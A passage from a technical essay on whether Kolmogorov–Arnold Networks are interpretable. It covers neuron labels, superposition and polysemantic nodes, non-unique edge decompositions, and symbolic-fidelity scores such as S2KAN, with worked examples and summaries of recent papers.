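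In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues then tested the best of these labels in two ways. They checked whether the neuron responds to all the text that fits its label and to nothing else, and whether changing its activation changes how the model handles the labelled concept. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in their labels.

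OpenAI had already pointed out a more basic limit, which is that the explanations describe what makes a neuron active but not how the network uses that activity. A neuron that responds to full stops would get the same label whether it helps the model begin the next word with a capital letter or helps it count sentences.

### Better results for neurons in 2026

By this time, many researchers had stopped using neurons as the unit of explanation. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons or other architectural components. Researchers often attributed this to superposition and addressed it by training a second network to re-express the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the activations using a few features from a long learned list. A transcoder also uses only a few features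 at a time, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that this assessment of neurons was too negative. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the model should favour "does" over "do". The researchers identified the MLP neurons that contributed most to this preference, replaced every other MLP neuron's activation with its average, and measured how much of the preference remained.

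About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost completely, with a neuron counted once for each word position at which it acts. When the researchers instead replaced only these neurons' activations with their averages, the preference nearly vanished. The model has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, and the set was as small as the sets of SAE features that others had used for the same purpose. In a second task, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The researchers found small groups of neurons for the separate steps and could change the model's answer by changing these groups' activations.

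Arora and colleagues also explain why neurons had compared badly before. Earlier studies had mostly looked at the output of an MLP layer, after its last set of weights has mixed the neurons. Sets drawn from the neurons before this mixing were about 100 times smaller. Each neuron's nonlinearity acts on that neuron alone, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons during training. This doesn't apply to the mixed outputs, which would also help explain why BERT's output entries were no more meaningful than random directions.

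Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reached a similar view by examining 13 transcoders trained on several open language models. They found that many of the learned features were copies of single neurons. In late layers, these copies typically made up about half of all feature activity, and 83% for the largest model in one family. The other features varied more between training runs, so they are less likely to reflect something fixed in the underlying model.

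Their results also show where neurons remain hard to read. A neuron was about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature at its highest activations, but noticeably harder over its whole range, because weaker activations came from several unrelated kinds of text. Neurons also did badly on very specific patterns. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 76% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. In early layers, few features matched any neuron.

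How understandable a network is depends on the number of connections between its neurons as well as on what the neurons mean. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The parts responsible for simple tasks often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with a few straightforward connections between them. However, making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main findings but presents evidence that the extracted parts don't always match what the full model does.

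On narrow tasks, a few hundred neurons can account for a model's behaviour, so the older claim that readable neurons explain nothing is out of date. Researchers found these neurons by choosing a behaviour, calculating which neurons affect it and changing activations to confirm the result, rather than by cataloguing every neuron. By analogy, a catalogue of all the curves in a large KAN would be a poor place to start, though the curves could be useful once someone knows which ones matter for a given behaviour.

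### Exact functions and guessed meanings

The analogy between neurons and edges has a limit, because a neuron label and an edge plot contain different kinds of information.

| | Neuron label | Edge plot |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "responds to questions about songs" | a curve close to log x |
| Subject | the inputs that make a neuron active | the change from one node's value to a term in the next node's sum |
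| Basis | a person's or model's guess from examples | the network's own parameters |
| Main risk of error | other inputs activate the neuron too | the reader misjudges the curve or matches it to the wrong formula |
| Missing | what later layers do with the neuron | what the node's value stands for |

The failures of neuron labelling therefore don't carry over directly to KANs. A new collection of text changed the label for neuron 221 from song titles to dates, but new inputs can't change an edge's function from a logarithm to a parabola. At most, they can push a node's value outside the range that the plot covers. However, the plot of an edge between hidden nodes doesn't connect the network to anything in the world, which a neuron label is at least meant to do.

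Node labels and edge plots could each supply what the other lacks. Suppose that a hidden node in a KAN for text equals the number of brackets still open, and that the edge function from it to the score for a closing bracket rises steeply as that number goes from 0 to 1, then levels off. The label and the plot together show that having one bracket open raises the score for a closing bracket, and that further open brackets make little difference. A reader with only the plot would see a curve over an unnamed quantity, and the label alone wouldn't show how the node affects the score.

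But researchers who label neurons in an MLP can already pair a guessed meaning with an exact function, because the weights leaving a neuron give its direct contribution to each node in the next layer. The functions in a KAN can vary more, since each edge leaving a node can have a different shape, while the edges leaving an MLP neuron all carry scaled copies of one curve.

That variety also requires a more complete label. A label based on the examples that give a node its highest values describes only the right-hand end of a plot's horizontal axis. If KAN nodes resemble the neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, such a label may be accurate there but wrong over the rest of the range. An edge function can have its most interesting bend in the middle, where the node's values come from a mixture of unrelated inputs. The plot would still show the bend exactly, but the reader would have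 no reliable description of the inputs that fall there.

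## Whether one node can carry several meanings

Superposition may explain why so many MLP neurons are polysemantic, and it could affect KAN nodes too. Nothing in a KAN's design rules it out, and learned edge functions add a new way for features to share a node.

### How two features can share one number

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition can arise in very small networks. They trained each network to pass a list of features through a smaller number of hidden nodes and then recover the list. The features were artificial and sparse, meaning that each was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Many real features are also sparse. For example, a language model may need to recognise Martin Luther King, but few passages mention him.

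In the smallest case, two features x₁ and x₂ pass through one hidden node. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or it can store both with opposite signs:

h = x₁ − x₂

A network can store two features, x₁ and x₂, in one node as h = x₁ − x₂ and then recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If x₁ is absent and x₂ is 0.5, h is −0.5 and the outputs are 0 and 0.5. The node has one meaning above zero and another below. But if both features are present at these values, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of error interference.

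Sharing a node is worthwhile when the two features rarely occur together. If each is present one time in 20, independently of the other, both are present only one time in 400, whereas a network that did not represent the second feature would be wrong one time in 20.

The ReLU is essential here. Without it, the outputs would be h and −h, so x₁ alone would produce a false value of −0.8 for x₂. For a network with no ReLU and equally important features, the error is roughly proportional to

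Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ lists the weights from feature i to the hidden nodes. The first sum grows when a feature is missing, and the second measures interference. Storing one feature, with weights 1 and 0, gives 1 + 0 = 1. Storing both, with weights 1 and −1, gives 0 + 2 = 2, so it is better to drop a feature. A ReLU turns the false negative values into zeros, which removes the interference whenever only one feature is present.

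With five features and two hidden nodes, how many features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When all the features were always present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own direction and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

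A node can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two nodes hold x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, no information is lost and there are as many nodes as features, but each node responds to both features. This is as inconvenient as superposition for someone reading edge plots.

### What changes in a KAN

Sparsity comes from the data, so it doesn't depend on which network is trained. A KAN node still holds one number, and a layer has a limited number of nodes. Each node may even carry more meanings than in an MLP, since Liu and colleagues report that KANs usually need much narrower layers.

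The two-feature example is already a KAN of shape [2,1,2]. The incoming edges are the straight lines x₁ and −x₂, and the outgoing edges are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), each a line with one bend. All four plots are easy to read, but the node between them has two meanings.

It is harder to say whether training would produce more or less sharing in a KAN than in an MLP. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the conditions for superposition looked quite different depending on the activation function, and that some functions seemed to cause more polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues list changing the activation function among the promising ways to control superposition, and KANs change it drastically by giving every edge its own function.

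*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* contrasts the two architectures by saying that KANs expose explicit edge functions "instead of hidden-unit polysemanticity". But edge functions don't replace nodes, because each one takes a node's value as its input.

### Two digits in one node

Learned edges can separate features in ways that a ReLU can't. Suppose that a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and that a KAN combines them in one hidden node:

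z = a + 10b

The incoming edges are straight lines with slopes of 1 and 10. One outgoing edge computes z mod 10, the remainder when the node's sum z is divided by 10, and another computes the tens digit of z.

| a | b | Node z | First outgoing edge (z mod 10) | Second outgoing edge (tens digit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 37 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 40 | 0 | 4 |

The first outgoing edge looks like a sawtooth and the second like a staircase. Both plots are easy to read, and together the two edges recover a and b exactly. Unlike the ReLU example, this one works even if both features are always present, so it doesn't depend on sparsity.

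How many meanings a node has depends on what its inputs stand for, which the outgoing edges don't show. If a and b are neighbouring digits on a page, it is fair to say that z has a single meaning, the two-digit number they spell out. But if a counts the open brackets in a text and b is a code for its language, the arithmetic and the plots stay the same, yet no ordinary concept covers both inputs.

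Elhage and colleagues suspected that networks would tend not to use nonlinear codes like this one, but called for experiments. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum before applying its nonlinearity, so it can pick out a feature in one step only if the feature is stored as a direction. To extract z mod 10, an MLP would need about 20 ReLUs and an extra layer. A KAN can do it with one edge, so their reason for doubt is weaker for KANs.

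Training can produce edges that read a number in this way. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to take a number between 0 and 1 and identify its first decimal digit, with one output for each of the ten digits. For 0.314, the output for 3 should be 1 and the others 0. Each learned edge function was a spike around the numbers with its first decimal digit, so the edge for 3 picks out the interval from 0.3 to 0.4.

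If a hidden node stored unrelated features in different intervals, spikes like these could separate them. In this task, however, the number was the network's input, so the network only had to learn to read it. The experiment does not show whether training would cause a node to store unrelated features.

In one of the knot networks, of shape [17,1,14], a single hidden node feeds all 14 outputs, one for each possible signature. The network combines 17 measurements of a knot into one number at that node, then predicts the signature from that number through 14 edges. It was right 81.6% of the time. The node probably still has a single meaning, because signatures are even numbers on a scale and one score could be enough to distinguish them.

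### How much a grid can unpack

The grid size limits how many values an outgoing edge can distinguish. To recover a to the nearest whole number, the sawtooth edge must be below 4.5 when a is 0 to 4 and above it when a is 5 to 9. As z goes from 0 to 99, the curve must cross that level 19 times. A spline with n bumps can cross a given level at most n − 1 times, so 19 crossings require at least 20 bumps. A cubic spline with a grid size of G has G + 3 bumps, so G must be at least 17, leaving aside the edge's SiLU term.

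The tens digit is much easier to recover. The straight line z/10 − 0.45 is always within 0.45 of it, so rounding the line's value gives the digit. On a coarse grid, a reader may therefore find an edge that uses b and none that uses a, even though the node still contains both.

A cubic spline with a grid size of G can also take any chosen values at G + 3 evenly spaced inputs. A grid size of 97 is therefore enough to return any function of two digits. Coarse grids leave room for simpler features. Suppose that a, b and c are yes-or-no features, each 0 or 1, and that

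z = a + 2b + 4c

Then z takes eight values, from 0 to 7. With a grid size of 5, an edge can return any chosen value at each of them, so three edges could return a, b and c exactly.

The three plots would look very different. The edge for a would switch between 0 and 1 seven times, and a careful reader might suspect from this that the node carries more than one feature. The edge for c would be near 0 at the first four values and near 1 at the last four, so it would look like a simple threshold, with no sign of the other two features.

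Each additional yes-or-no feature packed into a node doubles the number of values it needs, so ten features would need 1,024 values and a grid size of 1,021. An error of half a unit in z can also change the answer. And one node can't store two continuously varying features without loss, because any continuous function of two variables gives some different pairs the same value.

*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* audited edges with a grid size of 2, which leaves room for two yes-or-no features per node by this method. The curves became more varied on finer grids. But a coarse grid limits only what one edge can unpack. Several simple edges in a row can produce a curve with hundreds of peaks, as the tent map showed.

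### The hidden nodes of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

The theorem that inspired KANs also relies on nodes that mix inputs. It writes a continuous function of n inputs as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( φ_q1(x₁) + φ_q2(x₂) + … + φ_qn(xₙ) )

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1. Each inner sum is a hidden node, and each contains a term for every input. With four inputs, there are nine hidden nodes, and each one mixes all four.

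*A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes the inner functions as universal, meaning the same ones work for every target function f. For a given input, the hidden nodes therefore hold the same values whether the network computes a price or a temperature. These values encode where the input point lies, and the outer functions map them to the output.

The digit node can work in the same way. A single outgoing edge could return the product of a and b, with 21 at z = 37, 24 at z = 38 and 0 at z = 40. The network would have only three edges, but the plot of the last one would be a jagged curve that encodes the multiplication table.

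The theorem doesn't predict what training will produce. The functions it uses can be extremely irregular, and *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* warns against treating KANs as exact realisations of it. Liu and colleagues add layers partly so that the curves can be smooth. Some curves oscillated rapidly in their [4,9,1] network, which has exactly the shape the theorem gives for four inputs. The oscillation may mean that the network's nodes mixed inputs in a way similar to the theorem's, but Liu and colleagues did not examine what the nodes represented.

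### Mixed coordinates inside a transformer

In a language model, KAN layers usually take inputs that are less tangible than a digit. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each word or piece of a word. Its attention and feed-forward blocks alternately read this vector and add to it. When KAN layers replace the feed-forward blocks, the horizontal axis of an edge plot is one entry, or coordinate, of the vector. The model in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* uses vectors with 384 coordinates.

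In an ordinary transformer, there is little reason to expect a coordinate to mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues explain that you can mix the coordinates with an invertible matrix and adjust the surrounding weights to undo the mixing. The model's outputs stay the same, but each coordinate now holds a different blend of features. This fits the earlier finding that entries of BERT's output vector looked no more meaningful than random directions.

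If the inputs to KAN edges are such blends, the edge plots will show responses to blends. Suppose a coordinate c equals A + B, where A measures how formal a text is and B measures how likely it is to contain a date. A curve that rises after c = 1 may be responding to formality, to dates or to a little of both, and the plot can't distinguish these cases. The same rise may also be useful for one feature and an unwanted side effect for the other.

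In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe a corresponding problem with ordinary weights. When features share neurons, some connections between features are only by-products of the sharing. Olah and colleagues consider this a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining a model in general. A complete set of edge plots is meant to support a general explanation, so it would face the same obstacle if features share nodes.

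### Why KAN layers might separate features

There is a good counter-argument. A KAN applies its nonlinear functions to individual coordinates, so it can't undo an arbitrary mixing as an MLP can. Take two coordinates,

c₁ = A + B and c₂ = A − B

and suppose that a feed-forward block needs to compute A². An MLP's first set of weights can recover A as (c₁ + c₂)/2 before the nonlinearity acts on it. A single KAN layer has to apply its curves first and add afterwards. Written in terms of the coordinates, the target is

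A² = c₁²/4 + c₂²/4 + c₁c₂/2

Two parabolas give the first two terms, but no sum of one-variable curves can produce the product c₁c₂. If A had its own coordinate, one parabola would be enough. Training might therefore move features that need nonlinear processing onto separate coordinates. The same argument applies to the hidden nodes of any KAN, because each outgoing edge applies its curve to one node's value before anything is added to it.

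Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis, which they expect to make features more likely to line up with individual coordinates. The small sets of neurons found in the Llama study of verb agreement support this for MLPs.

A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each node carries one meaning, since MLP neurons have such a basis and many are still polysemantic. Training also puts little pressure on a KAN to separate features that only need to pass through linearly, because a KAN layer can unmix those as easily as an MLP layer can. And 384 coordinates are too few to give every person, place and grammatical pattern that a language model might represent its own coordinate. Elhage and colleagues note that large models contain information about people who aren't very prominent, and presumably about more of them than the models have neurons.

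KANs encourage different features to use separate nodes, but they also make it easier for features to share a node, because each outgoing edge can apply a different function to the node's value. We can't tell from the architecture alone which effect is stronger.

### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

The relevant work addresses this question only indirectly. Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) replaced the feed-forward blocks of a transformer with KAN layers whose edges are polynomials in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. They trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and its validation loss was 2.89, almost the same as that of a GPT-2 baseline with more parameters.

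To interpret the model, they trained SAEs on its activations and traced the resulting features back to polynomials on the edges. In a case study, they identified polynomials that handle sentiment, and propose changing selected polynomials to alter the model's outputs. As is usual with SAEs, using fewer active features made the reconstruction less accurate.

The use of SAEs suggests the researchers did not expect the nodes to be readable as they were. It is weak evidence that the nodes were polysemantic, because SAEs are a standard tool that people might apply anyway. The abstract reports no comparison between the nodes and the SAE features. It would be useful to count how many SAE features copy a single coordinate, as many transcoder features turned out to copy MLP neurons. A high proportion of copies would suggest that the KAN layers had separated the features.

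*Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) combines the two methods differently, by building an SAE with KAN-style curves. Cheon applied it to SONNY, an ordinary transformer that forecasts the weather and whose activation vector has 384 coordinates. In a standard SAE, each feature takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and passes it through a ReLU. In Cheon's version, KAN-SAE, each feature has its own learned spline instead. He trained both versions with room for 1,024 features.

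| | KAN-SAE | SAE with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Features counted as alive | 975 | 566 |
| Variation in the activations explained | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Pairs of features with a correlation above 0.3 | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| Median number of test days on which a feature was active (out of 53) | 51 | 1 |

An alive feature is one the SAE uses. KAN-SAE has 72% more of them, but the two counts used different tests. A ReLU feature counts as alive if it is ever active. A spline feature counts if at least one of its coefficients is larger than 1.4021, a threshold Cheon chose because it separated two clusters of values. He acknowledges that a principled criterion is still needed.

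More alive features don't necessarily mean a better explanation. KAN-SAE reconstructed the activations slightly less well, and its typical feature was active on almost every test day. A ReLU returns exactly zero for every negative input, but a spline doesn't have to be zero over any wide range. Cheon infers from KAN-SAE's 24% lower total activation that it uses fewer active features, but many small activations could produce the same total.

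His case studies give better support for particular features. One KAN-SAE feature was most active over western Europe on 27 June 2019, at the height of a heatwave, while the closest match in the standard SAE was centred over the Middle East. When Cheon added the KAN-SAE feature's direction to SONNY's activations at twice its normal scale, the forecast for Europe became 1.42 °C warmer on average, with little change elsewhere. For a typhoon in 2018, both SAEs had a feature centred within 3 degrees of the storm.

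None of this measures polysemanticity in a KAN, because SONNY isn't one. Each spline in KAN-SAE also acts on a weighted mixture of all 384 coordinates, whereas a KAN edge acts on one coordinate before any mixing. So the study suggests that learned curves can help find features once the right coordinates are combined, which a KAN's edge plots don't do.

### A direct test

No published study appears to have measured how many features each node of a trained KAN carries. The abstract of a talk, *Symbolic Regression, Sparsification, and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, claims that KANs have "less polysemantic neurons" but gives no measurement. It describes KANs as networks that have undergone a principled sparsification. This could reduce the number of features per node, since a node with only three incoming edges combines fewer inputs. But removing nodes also leaves fewer of them to carry the features.

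The toy model of Elhage and colleagues could be adapted to test whether one KAN node can carry several meanings. In one of their experiments, 20 sparse features pass through five hidden nodes. The corresponding KAN has shape [20,5,20] and 200 edges, half of them going into the hidden nodes. An experimenter would train this KAN, MLPs of the same shape, and MLPs with the same number of parameters to reproduce their inputs, while varying the sparsity of the features and the KAN's grid size.

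Measuring the sharing would be unusually easy. The contribution of feature i to hidden node q is just the edge function φ_qi(xᵢ). Let v_qi be how much this contribution varies across the data (its variance). Because the features are independent, these variances add up to the variance of the node, and the effective number of features in the node is

N_q = (Σᵢ v_qi)² / Σᵢ v_qi²

A node that carries one feature scores 1, and a node that carries two features equally scores 2. If one feature accounts for 90% of the variance and another for 10%, the score is about 1.2.

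The experimenter would also count how many features the network recovers accurately. If it recovers five or fewer and the nodes still score well above 1, the features are mixed but not necessarily in superposition. If it recovers more than five, some nodes must be shared. Replacing the sparse features with digits that are always present would test whether training produces codes like a + 10b, and whether those codes appear only above the grid sizes calculated earlier.

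*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that weight decay, which normally discourages large weights during training, is an effective way to change the degree of superposition in toy models. KANs are often trained with their own penalties on large or numerous edges. Comparing the two kinds of network at one setting could therefore mistake the effect of a penalty for an effect of the architecture, so both would need to be tested at a range of settings.

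Another version of the experiment could test whether KAN layers encourage features to separate. The experimenter would place a trainable matrix before a single KAN layer and train the network to output the absolute value of each feature, a task Elhage and colleagues used to study computation in superposition. With as many coordinates as features, the matrix could give each feature its own coordinate or leave them mixed. The experimenter could then reduce the number of coordinates to see how much of any separation remains when there are fewer coordinates than features.

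## Spread-out computation and decompositions that are not unique

Even if every node in a KAN had one clear meaning, many different sets of edge functions, called decompositions, could usually compute the same overall function. Training arrives at one of them partly by chance. Some of the alternatives differ in ways a reader can ignore, but others suggest quite different accounts of how the network works.

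### Shifts, scales and the order of nodes

As in an additive model, moving a constant from one curve to another that enters the same node doesn't change the network's output. Raising a hidden node's value by 5 and shifting every outgoing curve 5 units to the right also leaves the output the same. Swapping two hidden nodes in the same layer, together with all their edges, changes only the drawing, so a layer of five hidden nodes can be drawn in 120 orders.

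A node's scale is also arbitrary. In the division network, dividing both logarithms by 2.303 turns them into base-ten logarithms, and the network still divides correctly if its last edge computes 10ᶻ instead of eᶻ. Multiplying the node by −1 also works, but it turns both logarithm curves upside down, so the last curve has to fall instead of rise.

A convention, such as requiring every inner curve to average zero, can remove some of this freedom. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) proves that such a rule fixes the constants but not the scales, so the curves are still not unique, even if we ignore the order of the nodes.

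These changes do little harm, because a shifted and stretched logarithm is still recognisable as a logarithm, but they affect comparisons of size. If every curve entering a node shrinks by a factor of 100 and the outgoing curves compensate, a diagram that draws edges with small outputs faintly will fade all of the node's incoming edges, although the network computes exactly what it did before. It is safer to compare an edge only with others that enter the same node.

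A narrow network may allow only these changes. In any KAN of shape [2,1,1] that divides x by y exactly, the hidden node's value must be some function h(z), where z = log x − log y. That value is also the sum of a curve in x and a curve in y, so it can't contain an interaction between x and y. Since h(z) would contain an interaction wherever h bends, h must be a straight line. The curves in x and y must therefore be logarithms, apart from shifts and scales.

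A network with a single input has no sum to impose this restriction. For positive x, a KAN of shape [1,1,1] can compute x⁶ by squaring and then cubing, by cubing and then squaring, or by taking the logarithm z = ln x and then computing e⁶ᶻ. *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* shows that any continuous function that only rises or only falls can act on the middle value, as long as the next edge undoes it.

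### Two ways to multiply

A network can use logarithms to multiply positive numbers as well as divide them, since xy = exp(log x + log y). Liu and colleagues found that their multiplication network uses squares, which give the same product. The table compares the two networks for x = 2 and y = 3.

| | Logarithms | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | [2,1,1] | [2,2,1] |
| Edges from the inputs | log x and log y | x and y into node A, x² and y² into node B |
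| Hidden values | 1.79 | A = 5, B = 13 |
| Last edges | eᶻ | A²/2 and −B/2 |
| Output | 6 | 12.5 − 6.5 = 6 |
| Output if the edges from y return zero | 2 | 0 |

No shift or rescaling turns one network into the other. A reader could correctly describe the first as adding the logarithms of its inputs, and the second as squaring a sum and subtracting the unneeded part. The last row of the table shows that the networks respond differently to the same damage, so the difference between them is real.

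There is also more than one way to multiply with squares. For any number t other than zero,

xy = [(tx + y/t)² − (tx − y/t)²] / 4

because multiplying x by t and dividing y by t leaves the product unchanged. When t is 1, both inputs enter the hidden nodes through equally steep lines. When t is 3, the lines from x are nine times as steep as those from y, and a reader might conclude that the network relies mainly on x. But the output treats the two inputs identically.

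A general result confirms that the target function doesn't determine the edge curves. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) considers deep KANs in which every edge is either a straight line or a copy of one fixed continuous curve. These networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, provided the fixed curve isn't a straight line. It can be a parabola or a sine, for example. Finding sines on the edges of a KAN is therefore weak evidence that anything in the data oscillates. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Symbolic—KAN* that the theorem behind KANs guarantees that suitable curves exist without prescribing unique ones.

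MLPs have the same problem. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) shows that networks with different structures can compute the same function because of identities such as tanh(x) + tanh(−x) = 0, which lets two nodes cancel each other. The problem matters more in a KAN because people hope to learn from the shapes of its curves.

### Jobs shared between nodes

Extra width allows several nodes to share one job. Suppose that the output needs a log x term, and that two hidden nodes pass their values to the output unchanged. The edges from x to these nodes could be

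½ log x + sin(20x) and ½ log x − sin(20x)

Both plots show rapid ripples that cancel in the output, and neither looks like a logarithm. Any other two curves that add up to log x would give the same output. In a layer of 64 such nodes, each edge function could be one 64th of log x plus its own ripple, as long as the ripples cancel.

In this case, a patient reader could recover the logarithm by adding the plots. This doesn't work when the outgoing edges are curved, because each one distorts its node's value before the sum. Curved edges also make exact cancellation harder, but approximate cancellation is still possible, because a gently bent curve is nearly straight over a small range and the trained network's output only has to be approximately right.

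### A score for recognisable curves

Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, describe a very small KAN that is accurate but has unrecognisable curves. They trained it to compute sin(x)/x for x between 1 and 15. It had only two edges, both from x, and a node that multiplied their outputs. The obvious solution puts sin x on one edge and 1/x on the other, but multiplying the first curve by any function that is never zero and dividing the second by the same function leaves the product unchanged.

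The ordinary KAN made accurate predictions, but neither of the two curves it learned matched a sine or a reciprocal. S2KAN, the researchers' own method, found both. Symbolic fidelity, the share of a KAN's active edges whose curves are close to a short formula, was 0% for the ordinary KAN and 100% for S2KAN. Each percentage is based on two edges from one training run. In five more runs, the ordinary KAN was again accurate, but none of the ten curves it learned came close to a single sine or reciprocal (R² was at most 0.89).

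To compute the score, Bagrow and Bongard first decide which edges are active. An edge counts if the variance of its output is more than 1% of the variance of the node it enters, and if it also passes a very low threshold relative to the variance of the whole network's output. An active edge function φ then qualifies if some short formula s satisfies

‖φ − s‖ ≤ ε · sd(φ)

The left side is the root-mean-square gap between the curve and the formula over the values that reach the edge, and sd(φ) is the standard deviation of the edge's output. A tolerance ε of 0.01 requires an R² of at least 0.9999, and a tolerance of 0.1 requires at least 0.99. The user also chooses a list of basic functions and the maximum number, J, that a formula may use. The formal definition allows formulas to add, multiply and nest these functions, but the researchers searched only sums of shifted and stretched basic functions.

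The harmless freedoms barely affect the score because the formulas can shift and stretch, but the list of basic functions affects it a great deal. For the real-world data, that list contained only x, x² and sin x, so an exact logarithm would qualify only if a combination of those functions fit it over the relevant range.

The score also doesn't measure accuracy. When Bagrow and Bongard trained S2KANs with no hidden nodes on 2 sin(x) cos(y), all ten networks switched off every edge. These networks made no useful predictions but scored 100%, because the researchers assign that score to any network with no active edges.

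In the benchmark, an ordinary KAN with hidden nodes had lower symbolic fidelity than one without them when the target was log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1). A KAN with a single edge has to put the whole function on that edge, and its median symbolic fidelity was 100%, even with one-term formulas and a tolerance of 0.01. A KAN with three hidden nodes and six edges fitted the function just as well for practical purposes, but scored 0% with one term and 42% with three. The hidden layer adds depth as well as width, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

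### Choosing the curves during training

S2KAN is designed to make training favour recognisable curves. Each edge starts with a set of candidate terms: basic functions such as x and x², sines and cosines, and the usual spline with its SiLU, which together count as one term. Each term has a gate that ends up either open or closed.

Gradient-based training can't flip a switch, so each gate is temporarily a random number from 0 to 1, with some chance of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training adjusts these chances together with the curves. At the end, S2KAN keeps every item whose gate is more likely than not to be above zero. Training minimises

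½ log(error) + β · k · log(n) / (2n)

Here the error is the mean squared error, n is the number of training examples and k is the expected number of parameters in use. The setting β controls how strongly the method favours small models. It starts at zero so that the network can begin to fit the data before its size is penalised. A basic function uses one parameter and a spline uses 15. With 800 examples and β = 1, a basic function is worth keeping if it reduces the squared error by at least about 0.8%, and a spline if it reduces it by at least about 12%.

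Bagrow and Bongard compared S2KAN with ordinary KANs on four real datasets. The table gives medians over 30 training runs for each method. The strict score allows one term and a tolerance of 0.01, and the lenient score allows three terms and a tolerance of 0.1.

| | Wing-section noise | Concrete strength | Power plant output | Superconductor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | [5,5,1] | [13,32,1] | [4,5,1] | [5,5,1] |
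| Edges in use, KAN | 30 | 448 | 25 | 30 |
| Edges in use, S2KAN | 26 | 61 | 16 | 16 |
| Parameters, KAN | 450 | 6,720 | 375 | 450 |
| Parameters, S2KAN | 104 | 76 | 37 | 61 |
| Test R², KAN | 0.911 | 0.915 | 0.932 | 0.696 |
| Test R², S2KAN | 0.912 | 0.894 | 0.937 | 0.682 |
| Strict fidelity, KAN | 10.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strict fidelity, S2KAN | 22.4% | 77.8% | 35.5% | 19.4% |
| Lenient fidelity, KAN | 59.6% | 83.2% | 74.5% | 33.9% |
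| Lenient fidelity, S2KAN | 91.3% | 94.4% | 92.9% | 65.9% |

S2KAN was much smaller than the ordinary KAN on every dataset, slightly more accurate on two and slightly less accurate on two. On the concrete dataset, it came close to the ordinary KAN's accuracy with 61 edges instead of 448, which suggests how much redundancy a wide layer can hold. The same ordinary KAN has a fidelity score of 0% or 83% depending on the standard used, so a fidelity score means little unless its settings are reported.

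These scores depended on the menu of functions as well as on sparsity. Bagrow and Bongard also trained a version with gated splines and no other functions on the menu. It scored lower than the full method on every dataset at every setting. Removing edges leaves fewer curves to read, but the menu is much of the reason the remaining curves are recognisable.

S2KAN can also be less accurate than an ordinary KAN. In tests on ten benchmark formulas, with three network designs for each, the ordinary KAN had a typical error below 1% of the target's standard deviation in 29 of the 30 set-ups, compared with 23 for S2KAN. However, S2KAN's median fidelity was higher than the ordinary KAN's in 114 of 180 comparisons and tied in the other 66.

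A simulated ecosystem with three species shows more clearly that a model can have readable curves and still misrepresent the system. At β = 1, S2KAN reached 100% fidelity with three-term formulas, even at the strict tolerance, but its prediction error was five times the ordinary KAN's. The real system is chaotic, so small differences in its starting state grow over time. In the median S2KAN model, that growth rate fell to about zero, so the model had lost the system's most important property even though every active curve had a short formula. A weaker penalty on size largely avoided this. On another chaotic system, the Ikeda map from optics, S2KAN was both smaller and more accurate than the ordinary KAN.

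Bagrow and Bongard warn that symbolic fidelity measures individual curves, not how readable their composition is. A network that scores 100% can still have a cumbersome overall formula.

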